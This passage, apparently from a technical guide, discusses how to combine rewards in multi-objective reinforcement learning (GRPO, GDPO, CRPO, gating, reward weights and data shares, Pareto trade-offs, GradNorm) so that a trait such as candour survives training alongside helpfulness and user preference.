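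### Do the two findings contradict each other?

These findings contradict each other less than they seem to, partly because the researchers measured different things. Cai and colleagues report frequent conflicts, meaning that the cosine between two gradients is often negative. But a cosine that fluctuates between −0.05 and +0.05 can be negative half the time even though the gradients are nearly orthogonal on average. Ding and colleagues observed roughly this pattern between maths and question answering.

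Measuring the total weight change makes a steady pull in one direction easier to distinguish from noise. Over 500 steps, such a pull grows by a factor of 500, while independent noise grows only by a factor of about 22. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain cosines of 0.00001, unless the gradients kept changing direction during training. Training twice on the same task with different random seeds would show how much similarity the method can detect. However, total changes come from separate runs in which the tasks never had to share an update, so they can't reveal a conflict that appears only once a mixed model has learned the easy things, as in the later stages of Fang and colleagues' runs.

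The use of LoRA, a form of low-rank fine-tuning, probably matters less. Zhu and colleagues used it for much of their analysis, but they also used it for supervised training, where the updates overlapped heavily, so LoRA can't be the main reason the RL updates didn't. It may still hide a little interference. When they added up the separately trained updates, the combined model kept 97.5% of the specialists' performance with LoRA and 94% with full training.

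The difference in rewards matters more. Every task in Zhu and colleagues' main experiments has a right answer, and the skills needed for a logic puzzle and a programming problem may well depend on different parts of the model. A chat reward model scores the manner of an answer, which is something every answer has. Cai and colleagues saw signs of a direct clash between maths and chat training, since maths training usually made the model's word choices less varied and chat training made them more varied.

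Objectives can also interfere when their gradients are nearly orthogonal. Ding and colleagues found that joint training left the model worse at maths than a maths specialist, although the full-model cosine between the maths and question-answering gradients was close to zero. When they trained on the domains in sequence, question answering lowered the maths score from 66.5 to 59.9. They attribute much of this to curvature. After maths training, the maths gradient is close to zero, so the first-order rule predicts that further small changes will barely affect maths. But a change in a direction where the maths objective curves sharply can still harm performance. In directions they had identified as risky, the maths objective curved 4 to 7 times as sharply as in comparable random directions.

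Updates from different domains mostly changed different neurons, but maths and question answering relied on many of the same neurons when producing answers. Undoing a selected part of the question-answering update, with a budget of 9.8%, recovered 57% of the lost maths accuracy without retraining. Creative writing, which a judge model scored, shared far fewer active neurons with the other three domains.

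Zhu and colleagues' mixed run with LoRA also scored below the specialists, most clearly on science (43.2% against 48.5%). They suggest, citing Wu and colleagues, that unequal gradient lengths may be part of the cause.

None of these studies measured a candour gradient, so applying their results to character training is an inference. The most plausible inference is that the candour and maths gradients are close to orthogonal, and that maths training harms candour, if at all, by dominating the update or through curvature. Candour and user preference both reward particular ways of talking to people, so their gradients could have a clearly negative cosine, at least on prompts where the honest answer is unwelcome. A developer training on both maths and user preference should measure each gradient against the candour gradient separately, because adding them together first could let a large, harmless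 maths gradient mask a strong conflict between preference and candour.

### Four readings to record during training

Two further measurements can be computed from the scores alone, without a backward pass. The first is the covariance between the candour reward and the total score within each prompt, which predicts whether reinforcing high-scoring replies will raise candour. The second is the share of candour groups that give no signal because every response gets the same candour score. This share helps explain the length of the candour gradient. If 80% of groups show no variation, the average candour gradient is a fifth as long as it would be over the remaining groups alone. The developer may then need better prompts, because a higher weight would mostly amplify noise from the few groups that still vary.

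The lengths and cosines in this table are values corrected for noise, averaged over several nearby checkpoints.

| Reading | What it suggests | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| **Length ratio:** the general gradient is several times as long as the candour gradient | Candour has little influence on the update. Dilution is likely, and even a mild conflict could stop candour improving. | How much candour the model still has to learn, or how Adam will change the balance |
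| **Cosine:** below the threshold set by the weights and lengths | The general objective is weakening candour at this checkpoint. | Whether the conflict will last. A cosine near zero also doesn't rule out damage through curvature, or conflict within single modules. |
| **Reward covariance:** negative between candour and the total score | The combined reward favours less candid replies to these prompts, so reversal is likely. | Harm that reaches candour from other prompts through shared parameters |
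| **Groups with no candour variation:** a large share | Most candour prompts are teaching the model nothing about candour. | Whether the replies are all candid or all flattering, which requires the average score, or whether the general objectives made them so, which requires a trait-only run |

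## Combining rewards without losing the trait's signal

When a response receives several rewards, the trait reward can be outweighed by the others before the gradient is computed. Suppose a model writes four responses to one prompt. A reward model scores their helpfulness from 0 to 10, and a judge gives 1 to responses that show the trait and 0 to the others.

| Response | Helpfulness | Trait | Advantage, scores summed first | Advantage, each score normalised first |
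|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | +1.39 | +0.34 |
| B | 6 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.55 |
| C | 4 | 1 | −0.28 | +0.55 |
| D | 2 | 1 | −1.39 | −0.34 |

In the fourth column, GRPO normalises the totals (8, 6, 5 and 3). Both responses with the trait get negative advantages, so the update discourages the trait even though the trait has its own reward. The last column shows the advantages from normalising each score within the group before adding them. Response C, the more helpful of the two responses with the trait, now has the highest advantage. The covariance between the trait and the advantage rises from −0.42 to +0.05, so by the covariance law described earlier, the update slightly strengthens the trait.

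The trait responses lose in the fourth column because the two rewards are on different scales. Helpfulness has a standard deviation of 2.24 in this group and the trait only 0.5, so helpfulness determines how the totals rank. Dividing the helpfulness scores by ten would give totals of 0.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.2, and the trait responses would win, although neither grader's ranking would change.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that when GRPO normalises a sum of rewards, the advantage follows the rewards that vary most. They also observed this when they trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Before training, 14.7% of the model's outputs were not in Chinese. After GRPO, the figure was 68.7%, because text in other languages scored well on readability. When they normalised each reward separately,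 the figure was 5.6%.

### GDPO

The best-known version of separate normalisation is GDPO, which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, published in January 2026. It has three steps. For each reward $k$, GDPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adds the results, with weights if the developer wants them. Finally, it normalises the sums across the whole batch, so that advantages don't grow as the developer adds rewards:

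$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

Liu, Dong and colleagues mainly address a problem they call collapse, which is separate from the problem of units. Suppose each group has two responses, scored on two rewards that are each 0 or 1. In one group, the better response earns one reward and the other earns none, so the totals are 1 and 0. In another, the better response earns both, so the totals are 2 and 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the totals and gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both groups, so earning both rewards counts no more than earning one. GDPO gives +1 and −1 in the first group and +2 and −2 in the second, and the batch step keeps that difference.

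Collapse can also occur within a group, where a response that earns only the first reward gets the same advantage as one that earns only the second. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to caption images, shows that this also happens with continuous judge scores, where any two responses with equal totals get equal advantages.

GDPO only partly solves this. Within one group it is still a weighted sum, with each reward weighted by one over its standard deviation, so different combinations of scores can still tie. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses, where the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. By their own formula the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, although they state that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here. If a trait reward and a general reward are perfectly negatively correlated on a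 prompt and have equal weights, neither method gets any training signal from that prompt.

The experiments cover tool use, maths and code. The maths runs had a length limit of 4,000 tokens, and the code runs had three rewards (tests passed, length and freedom from bugs).

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
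| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME maths, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME maths, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Apps coding, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Tests passed | 28.1% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| | Code with bugs | 32.9% | 20.3% | 18.8% |

GDPO usually does better than GRPO, but most of the gains are a few points, and GRPO was slightly ahead on some maths tests. The tool-use results are the most reliable because they are averages over five runs.

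Some developers use a simpler fix, which is to drop the division by the standard deviation from GRPO. When Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this in another tool-use run, accuracy was 29.3%, close to ordinary GRPO, but 0% of answers were correctly formatted. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so the model improved on correctness and never learned the format. A trait scored by a yes-or-no judge could easily have a narrower reward range than the other objectives and go unlearned in the same way.

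Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) report much worse results for GDPO in *DVAO*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths with rewards for accuracy and length. The untrained model averaged 25.8% over five benchmarks. After GDPO, it kept 97.8% of its answers within the length limit, but its average score fell to 13.4%. Summing the rewards before normalising them gave 39.0%. Normalising each reward separately but omitting the final batch step gave 38.8%, so the failure probably came from the batch step or its implementation. However, Liu, Dong and colleagues found that omitting this step sometimes stopped training from converging. A developer should test both versions on a small run.

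Jiang and colleagues' own method averaged 42.2%. It multiplies each normalised reward by that reward's standard deviation in the group, which undoes the division done in normalisation. They assume that every reward runs from 0 to 1. On the raw scores in the four-response example, their method would again discourage both trait responses.

Another option is to combine the objectives' gradients instead of their advantages. Fang and colleagues do this in a method they compare with GDPO.

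### Rewards that oppose each other

Separate normalisation made the trait's covariance positive in the example, but only just. The reason is that helpfulness and the trait are strongly opposed in this group, with a correlation $\rho$ of −0.89. When two normalised rewards have equal weight, the covariance of each one with the summed advantage is

$$1+\rho$$

In this example the value is 0.11, compared with 1 if the trait were the only reward. With two equally weighted rewards, the formula can't be negative, so separate normalisation never gives the trait a negative covariance in any group, although the trait may gain very little.

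Ichihara and colleagues saw this in an instruction-following task. One reward model tended to score long answers higher, and a second reward was higher for answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's score on the first from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.37. With separate normalisation, the scores were 5.28 and 0.42, almost the same as before training. They consider this the right outcome when two important rewards conflict, but for a developer trying to instil a trait, the run has failed because the model has barely changed.

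The guarantee also fails with a third reward. If a second general reward opposes the trait as strongly as helpfulness does, the trait's covariance becomes 1 − 0.89 − 0.89, or about −0.8. Two general rewards that measure nearly the same thing can therefore outweigh the trait, so it may be better to merge them before normalising. Otherwise the trait needs a larger weight.

*GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops responses on which the rewards disagree, to avoid this cancellation. After normalising each reward separately, the strict version discards any response with a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. A softer version keeps a response if enough of its advantage remains when its advantages on the different rewards are added. Both versions also give less weight to prompts that lose many responses.

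They tested the method with a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average of the two scores was 5.43 with GRPO, 5.60 with GDPO and 5.70 with the strict filter. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama, the corresponding averages were 5.76, 5.76 and 5.81. The same reward models supplied the training rewards and scored the tests, so part of the gain may come from exploiting their quirks.

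Whether filtering helps a trait depends on the responses in the group. In the four-response example, every response is above average on one reward and below average on the other. The strict filter discards all four, as does the softer one at the thresholds that Liu, Liu and colleagues used. In the food-van group described earlier, the filter works well. It discards the blunt reply and the flattering one. It keeps the reply that names the flaw and reworks the plan, which training then reinforces, and the reply that only fixes the grammar, which training discourages. Filtering is therefore useful when the model can already combine the trait with helpfulness, but otherwise it removes the prompts where the trait most needs training.

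### When the trait judge is noisy or nearly constant

Dividing by a small standard deviation turns small differences into large advantages. Suppose the trait judge scores the four responses 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, a difference that may mean nothing. After normalisation, the first three get −0.58 and response D gets +1.73. Adding the normalised helpfulness scores gives D, the least helpful of the four, a total of +0.39, so the update reinforces it because of a 0.01 difference in trait score.

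*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a bound on this effect for GRPO. All else being equal, the minimum squared error in a prompt's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples this minimum.

Giving the trait's reward a smaller coefficient may not help. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), on GRPO training of agents, shows that when a small extra reward supplies nearly all the variation being normalised, lowering its coefficient doesn't change the update, because normalisation divides the coefficient out. When each reward is normalised separately, this always happens to a coefficient applied to the raw score, so a weight has an effect only if the developer applies it after normalising.

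In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to talk with simulated dementia patients. Many of their rewards are tied at zero, so with standardised scores, one unusual response shifts the group's mean and gives all the tied responses a negative advantage. The researchers instead use ranks spread from −1 to +1 and give tied responses their average rank. This reduces the problem, though they say it avoids it. In the example above, the odd response gets +1 instead of +1.73, and the three tied responses still get −0.33, because the advantages have to sum to zero. Ranking also treats a reward difference of 0.01 the same as a difference of 1.

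Dividing by a standard deviation that doesn't depend on the group is a better safeguard against a noisy judge. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on an earlier dataset, and kept them fixed. The model did not sacrifice one reward for the other, and it did nearly as well as with group normalisation. They concluded that a reasonable reward scale matters more than normalising within each group. If the trait score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across the dataset, a difference of 0.01 hardly affects the advantages. However, the fixed values become wrong when the prompts change, which they found can make learning unstable. A developer who prefers group statistics can set a minimum for the standard deviation, based on how much the judge's scores vary when it scores the same response twice.

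Separate normalisation also changes the effective weights of the rewards, sometimes to the trait's disadvantage. In the four-response example, it has the same effect within the group as multiplying the trait score by 4.47, the ratio of the two standard deviations. In the food-van group, candour has the larger standard deviation (0.5, compared with 0.25 for preference), so separate normalisation reduces its relative weight. This lowers the correlation between candour and the advantage from 0.87 to 0.45 and, as shown earlier, makes the blunt reply's advantage negative. Separate normalisation increases the relative weight of whichever reward has the smaller standard deviation, and because the standard deviations differ from prompt to prompt, the effective weights do too.

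The weights also don't depend on how much the model still has to learn. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, object that under GDPO, a reward already near its maximum keeps its full influence as long as it still varies within groups. They shrink each reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. In maths runs with easier rewards for length and format, this gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, each based on one training run. The rule would help with a rare trait, because the trait's average reward is low. It would be less suitable for preserving a trait the model has already learned, because the trait's weight would be small by then.

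### CRPO and assigned characters

The work closest to character training is about role-play. In *CRPO*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to answer as a character described in the prompt, such as a young woman in Ho Chi Minh City who struggles to support herself. They argue that GRPO weakens such characters because, if every response in a group sounds like a generic assistant, the most logical one still gets a positive advantage, and the model learns to answer generically.

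CRPO splits the reward into a task part and a style part. For the task, it compares responses within the group, as GRPO does, since some questions are harder than others. For style, it compares each response with the character's own record:

$$A^{\text{style}}_i=\frac{R^{\text{style}}_i-\bar\mu_c}{\bar\sigma_c}$$

Here $\bar\mu_c$ and $\bar\sigma_c$ are running averages of the mean and standard deviation of past style scores for character $c$. The total weights the task at 0.55 and style at 0.45. If a character's past scores average 0.6 and a new group scores between 0.30 and 0.35, every response gets a negative style advantage, whereas group normalisation would have given the best of them a positive one.

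CRPO also adds a generic response to each group as a negative example. The model writes six responses in character, then a seventh without the character profile. If all six score 1 for style, on their own they would get advantages of zero, and nothing would reinforce the style. If the seventh scores 0, group normalisation gives each of the six +0.41 and the generic one −2.45. The third part of CRPO weakens updates on responses that the model doesn't clearly distinguish from generic ones, and relaxes the KL penalty for characters that are harder to fit.

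Tang, Chen and colleagues write that they compare the style scores with the character's record and then normalise them within the group. Taken literally, this would completely cancel the record's effect, because subtracting a group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes any constants applied beforehand.

Qwen3-8B was trained on 650 examples from CharacterBench, a role-play benchmark. "Own traits" refers to how well the model keeps to the traits in its profile.

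| Model | Average of 13 scores | Own traits | Human-likeness | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.70 | 4.56 | 3.45 | 3.27 |
| GRPO | 3.83 | 4.19 | 3.41 | 3.30 |
| GDPO | 3.86 | 4.78 | 3.10 | 3.09 |
| CRPO | 4.04 | 4.99 | 3.30 | 3.13 |
| CRPO without separate task and style parts | 3.81 | 4.29 | 3.01 | 2.92 |
| CRPO without the third part | 3.96 | 4.97 | 3.02 | 3.11 |
| CRPO without the generic response | 3.94 | 4.99 | 3.22 | 3.03 |

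GRPO left the model worse at keeping to its own traits than it was before training, while both methods that separate the rewards made it better. This is some of the most direct evidence that how rewards are combined can determine whether a model keeps a character. In the ablations, which remove one part at a time, splitting task from style matters most. Removing the generic response lowers the average score by 0.10 but doesn't lower the score for the model's own traits. Merging task and style also reduces engagement more than removing the generic response does, although Tang, Chen and colleagues write that removing the generic response hurts engagement most.

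Despite CRPO's gains, human-likeness and engagement both fell below the untrained model's scores, and the same happened with Llama-3.2-3B. The comparison with GDPO is also uncertain. Tang, Chen and colleagues wrongly describe GDPO in one place as a method that uses "generative flows", so the algorithm they ran may not have been GDPO.

Role-play differs from a lasting assistant character in ways that affect both of CRPO's main ideas. A role-playing model reads its character in the prompt, so it can show the traits from the first training step by following instructions, whereas a candid assistant has to be candid even when the prompt doesn't mention candour. The assistant's prompt also has no profile to remove, so the negative example would have to come from elsewhere, such as the original model or a prompt that asks for flattery. Penalising a generic assistant's answers is fine when training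 a model to play a pirate, but for an everyday assistant it could penalise what the general objectives teach.

Candour is easier on some prompts than on others, so using one running baseline for all of them can cause problems. If an assistant is candid in 90% of its replies about spelling but only 20% of its replies about wedding speeches, a single average would reward most of the spelling replies and penalise most of the speech replies. A separate average for each type of prompt would avoid this.

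### Groups in which no response shows the trait

None of these ways of combining scores can help if no response in the group shows the trait. Such a group wouldn't change the model if the trait were the only thing rewarded, but with several rewards it still does, because the responses differ in helpfulness. If all four replies flatter the user, they get the same trait score, so the trait reward has no effect and the update reinforces whichever flattering reply the user would like best.

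A historical baseline like CRPO's doesn't solve this. It gives all four replies the same negative trait advantage, but an equal advantage for every possible reply has no effect on average, because the updates that raise each reply's probability average to zero.

A common remedy is to filter out uniform groups. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps only prompts with both correct and incorrect responses, so that every batch is full of useful prompts. Applying this filter to a trait would stop groups in which every response flatters from teaching flattery. But it would also exclude prompts where every response lacks the trait, so the model would never improve on them.

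Larger groups help only when the trait isn't too rare. If 1% of replies are candid, a developer has to sample about 230 replies to one prompt for a 90% chance of getting a candid one.

Prompting for the trait while sampling usually takes less compute. In a group of eight, two replies might come from a prompt with an added instruction to point out serious flaws, and six from the ordinary prompt. If only those two are candid, the candour reward gives them +1.73 each and the other six −0.58. CRPO does the reverse by adding one generic response that lacks the trait.

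What the model learns then depends on whether the developer keeps the instruction in the prompt during the update. With the instruction, the model learns to be candid when told to be. Without it, the model can learn to be candid by default, but GRPO assumes that the replies were sampled with the same prompt used in the update. Suppose a word had a probability of 0.5 with the instruction and has 0.05 without it. The correct probability ratio starts at 0.1, so the word counts for a tenth as much as usual. Computing both probabilities without the instruction makes the ratio start at 1, but the gradient estimate is then biased. This method is closer to supervised training on good examples, and the developer should keep the share of such replies small.

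Song and colleagues' method is the closest published one to this. They put ten caregiving strategies in the prompt, and the model can choose among them at each turn. The strategies stay in the prompt throughout training, so the work doesn't show whether a behaviour survives once they are removed. Qu and colleagues' use of partial solutions to hard maths problems, described earlier, is better evidence that help during sampling can restore learning, although it involved a skill rather than a trait.

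### Adding rewards or gating one on another

Adding rewards lets a response make up for a missing trait by being more helpful. Gating prevents this by counting one reward only if another reaches a threshold. In the table, the middle column counts helpfulness only for responses with the trait, and the last column counts the trait only for responses that score at least 5 for helpfulness. All three columns sum the rewards before normalising.

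| Response | Rewards added | Helpfulness gated on the trait | Trait gated on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, no trait) | +1.39 | −0.94 | +1.34 |
| B (6, no trait) | +0.28 | −0.94 | +0.45 |
| C (4, trait) | −0.28 | +1.41 | −0.45 |
| D (2, trait) | −1.39 | +0.47 | −1.34 |

Gating the helpfulness reward on the trait encourages both trait responses and still gives the more helpful one a higher reward. Gating the trait reward on helpfulness removes the trait reward altogether, because neither trait response reaches the helpfulness threshold.

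Liu, Dong and colleagues tested gating on maths with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Brevity was much easier for the model than correctness, and cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often it exceeded the limit. When they gated the length reward, counting it only for correct answers, accuracy on AIME with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With gating in place, lowering the weight on length had a steady and predictable effect. By analogy, if pleasing the user is easier than being candid, a developer should count the preference reward only for candid answers.

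A gate can also enforce a limit that isn't itself a goal. Ye and colleagues count a caption's writing quality only if its length is within a set range of the reference caption's. They chose this over a gradual length penalty, which they say would push captions towards the reference length too early in training. Song and colleagues use a stricter gate for safety. If a conversation breaks a safety rule, they replace all its other advantages with a fixed negative one. The conversation then scores lower than any safe one, as long as the fixed value is lower than any advantage the ordinary rewards can produce.

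With gating, if no response in a group shows the trait, every score is zero, so the model learns nothing about the trait or helpfulness from that prompt. That is better than learning flattery, but early in training it could waste most of the trait prompts. Judge errors also do more harm, because a candid reply that the judge misreads loses both rewards. And a sound business plan has no flaw to name, so a gate that requires criticism would teach the model to invent some. The gate should instead require that the reply not hide a serious flaw, which a reply to a sound plan can satisfy.

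A gate with a low threshold is also easy to game. If one sentence of criticism is enough to pass it, the model can get a higher preference reward by surrounding that sentence with praise. Keeping a graded trait reward alongside the gate reduces this incentive, because clearer criticism still raises the trait reward.

The choice between adding and gating rewards depends on the trait. Adding suits warmth, which comes in degrees, because most developers would accept a slightly cooler answer if it were more accurate. Telling someone that their loan repayments exceed their likely income is closer to a minimum requirement, so it should be gated, since polish in the rest of the reply can't make up for leaving it out.

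## Setting reward weights and data proportions

When the objectives have separate prompt sets, a developer who wants more candour from a mixed run can raise the candour weight, so that each scored reply moves the model further, or raise the share of candour prompts in the batch. On average the two do the same thing. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026), on RL for several kinds of reasoning, writes its objective as a sum in which each domain's sampling share multiplies its expected reward. If $f$ is an objective's share of the batch and $w$ is a weight on its advantages, the average update is

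$$g=f_{\text{trait}}\,w_{\text{trait}}\,g_{\text{trait}}+f_{\text{gen}}\,w_{\text{gen}}\,g_{\text{gen}}$$

The average gradient depends only on the products $fw$, where $f$ is each type of prompt's share of the data and $w$ is its reward weight. If half the prompts are about candour and both weights are 1, each gradient has a coefficient of 0.5. If only 5% are about candour, a candour weight of 10 and a general weight of about 0.53 give the same average.

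As with separate normalisation, the weight has to multiply the advantage, not the raw reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) mixes maths problems, scored 0 or 1, with chat prompts scored by a reward model, and divides the chat scores by 20 to bring the scales closer. This works because the training algorithm is PPO. It would have no effect with GRPO, which cancels the scaling when it divides by each group's standard deviation.

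### Where weights and shares differ

A large weight on a few prompts gives a much noisier update than a small weight on many. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) showed this for supervised learning in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. Suppose an objective should supply a fraction $a$ of the update but makes up a fraction $f$ of the data. Its noise variance is proportional to $a$ if the developer samples it at the right rate, and to $a^2/f$ if the developer increases its weight instead. For candour at $a=0.5$ and $f=0.05$, these values are 0.5 and 5. In a batch of 128 prompts, weighting would use about six candour prompts instead of 64, and the standard deviation of the noise would be about three times as large.

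The choice between resampling and reweighting data can change where training ends up. An and colleagues give an example with one parameter and two minima, where the data that favour the better minimum should count for 60% of the loss but make up only 10% of the samples. By their formula, the better minimum is stable at learning rates up to 2 with resampling, but only up to 0.33 with reweighting. At a rate of 0.5, a reweighted run that started next to the better minimum moved to the worse one within a few steps. In a similar example, a reweighted run left the better minimum even at a rate of 0.12.

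A few heavily weighted prompts can make the batch gradient large enough to trigger gradient clipping, which scales down the whole update, including the part from general prompts. Tokens with a weight of 10 also reach GRPO's ratio-clipping limit sooner and then contribute no gradient, so their effective weight is below 10.

When trait prompts are scarce, a larger share has the drawback of repeating them more often. A run of 400 steps with 128 prompts each uses 51,200 prompts. With 2,000 candour prompts available, a 5% share goes through them about 1.3 times and a 50% share about 13 times. The model writes new replies on each pass, so it can't just memorise answers, but it can learn what those 2,000 prompts have in common and which kinds of reply to them the judge scores highly. A high reward weight doesn't solve the shortage, because it makes the model learn more from each use of the same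 prompts.

The share of prompts a developer assigns to a task may also differ from the share the model learns from, because a group of responses with identical rewards contributes nothing. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a model on number puzzles, logic puzzles and ARC, a test of finding the rule behind a pattern. ARC prompts produced groups with identical rewards much more often than the logic puzzles did, so ARC had less influence than its share suggested. Suppose candour prompts make up 20% of the batch and 80% of their groups have identical rewards, compared with 50% of the general groups. Candour then supplies only 9% of the groups the model learns from.

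Their remedy is to apply the target proportions to the groups that remain after uniform ones are discarded. The sampler tracks the fraction $\rho$ of each task's groups that it discards and multiplies the number of prompts it draws from that task by $1/(1-\rho)$, up to a cap. In the candour example, candour prompts would have to make up 38% of the draws to supply 20% of the usable groups. This takes a lot of extra sampling, which is worthwhile only if the model can still learn from those prompts. If most groups are uniform because every reply is already candid, the developer should let candour's share of the usable groups fall.

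### Trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

A model is on the Pareto front if no other attainable model scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes this front from the convex hull, which contains the trade-offs that are best for some positive weights. The difference matters when the front curves inwards. Suppose training could produce only these three models, and the candour and preference weights add up to 1.

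| Model | Candour | Preference | Total, candour weight 0.3 | Total, weight 0.5 | Total, weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Moderate | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Flattering | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

All three models are on the Pareto front, but no weight makes the moderate model the best. When the candour weight passes 0.5, the best model switches from the flattering one to the blunt one. A developer who tries several weights may therefore see no change over a wide range, then a sudden change. If the moderate model scored 0.70 on both objectives, it would be the best at every weight between a third and two thirds. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) makes the general point that weighted sums find only the convex part of a front.

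Tchebycheff scalarisation can reach the moderate model. For each objective, it measures a model's shortfall from the best attainable score, here 0.9, and it minimises the largest weighted shortfall. Before weighting, the moderate model's largest shortfall is 0.35, compared with 0.6 for the other models, so equal weights favour it. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) favours this method for multi-objective RL on theoretical grounds.

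A model can also fill the gap by varying its behaviour at random. If it is blunt half the time and flattering half the time, it averages 0.60 on both objectives and beats the moderate model. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that in the decision problems it studies, mixtures of this kind give the front no inward curves, and that two objectives never require mixing more than two fixed policies. In theory, then, a weighted sum loses little. But an assistant that tells one would-be caterer the truth and flatters the next doesn't have a steady character, even if its average candour is fine. Checking how candour scores spread across repeated replies to the same prompt can separate this model from one that is moderately candid every time, which checking the average can't do.

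Theory gives little guidance on how serious the limitation is for large networks. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) explains that trying enough weights can reach the whole Pareto front if the losses are convex. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that this fails in general even for two-layer linear networks. It also acknowledges that weighted sums do well in experiments on modern networks, and says that no theory explains why.

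### Seven methods on three small models

Most runs may never reach the front, which is a more basic problem than its shape. Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems with three rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Simple rules set each reward to 0 or 1. They tried seven established methods, first with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm without clipping, and then with GRPO. Every method worsened or failed to improve some objective on at least one model.

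| Method | How it balances the objectives | Failure reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Equal weights throughout | Quickly lost accuracy on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 |
| Dynamic weighting | Adjusts the weights during training, using gradients | The same |
| GradNorm | Brings gradient lengths to set targets | Quickly lost accuracy on the original Qwen2.5 |
| Lagrangian | Maximises accuracy, and raises the other weights while those rewards are below 0.9 | Kept accuracy but did much worse on conciseness and clarity |
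| PAMA | A version of MGDA adapted to language models | Kept accuracy but didn't improve the other two |
| Tchebycheff | Scores each response by its largest weighted shortfall | Kept accuracy with GRPO but collapsed with REINFORCE |
| MGDA | Finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients | Interference on some models |

The relative sizes of the rewards may explain this more simply than conflicting gradients, which are an unlikely cause because the cosines reported earlier were mostly non-negative. Suppose that reasoning at length raises a small model's chance of a correct answer from 10% to 40% but forfeits a conciseness reward of 1. With equal weights, the long answer gains 0.3 on accuracy and loses 1 on conciseness, so training favours short answers that are usually wrong. Accuracy would need more than 3.3 times the weight of conciseness to reverse this. A reward for brief, pleasant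 replies could outweigh a reward for candour in the same way if explaining a flaw takes a paragraph.

The results also depended heavily on the model. Qwen3-1.7B could improve on all three objectives under the same procedures that failed on the Qwen2.5 models. Lu and Jiang connect this difference to how likely a model already is to give the best response, how far that response outscores the others, and how evenly a change in parameters affects the model's word probabilities. Reward weights that work on one model are therefore only a first guess for another.

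*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), which introduced the dynamic method, reports that the method beat several fixed weightings on the same three objectives. The weight on conciseness dropped quickly to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy, whose weight kept growing. Shifting weight from conciseness to accuracy is the right direction in the example above. On Lu and Jiang's instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, however, the same method still lost accuracy early.

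### GradNorm

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, designed an algorithm that adjusts weights so that tasks learn at similar rates. At each step it does the following:

1. Measure the length $G_i$ of each task's weighted gradient, usually in the last layer that the tasks share, and the average length $\bar G$.
2. Divide each task's current loss by its loss at the start. Divide the result by its average over all tasks to get $r_i$, which is above 1 for tasks that are behind.
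3. Set each task's target length to $\bar G\,r_i^{\alpha}$, and adjust the weights to reduce the gaps $|G_i-\bar G\,r_i^{\alpha}|$.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks.

With $\alpha=0$, the weights make all the weighted gradients the same length. If the candour gradient has length 1 and the general gradient has length 4, the weights settle at 1.6 for candour and 0.4 for the general objective. A positive $\alpha$ also gives more weight to tasks that are learning more slowly. If candour still has 90% of its initial loss and the general objective has 50%, then $\alpha=1.5$ moves the weights to about 1.81 and 0.19.

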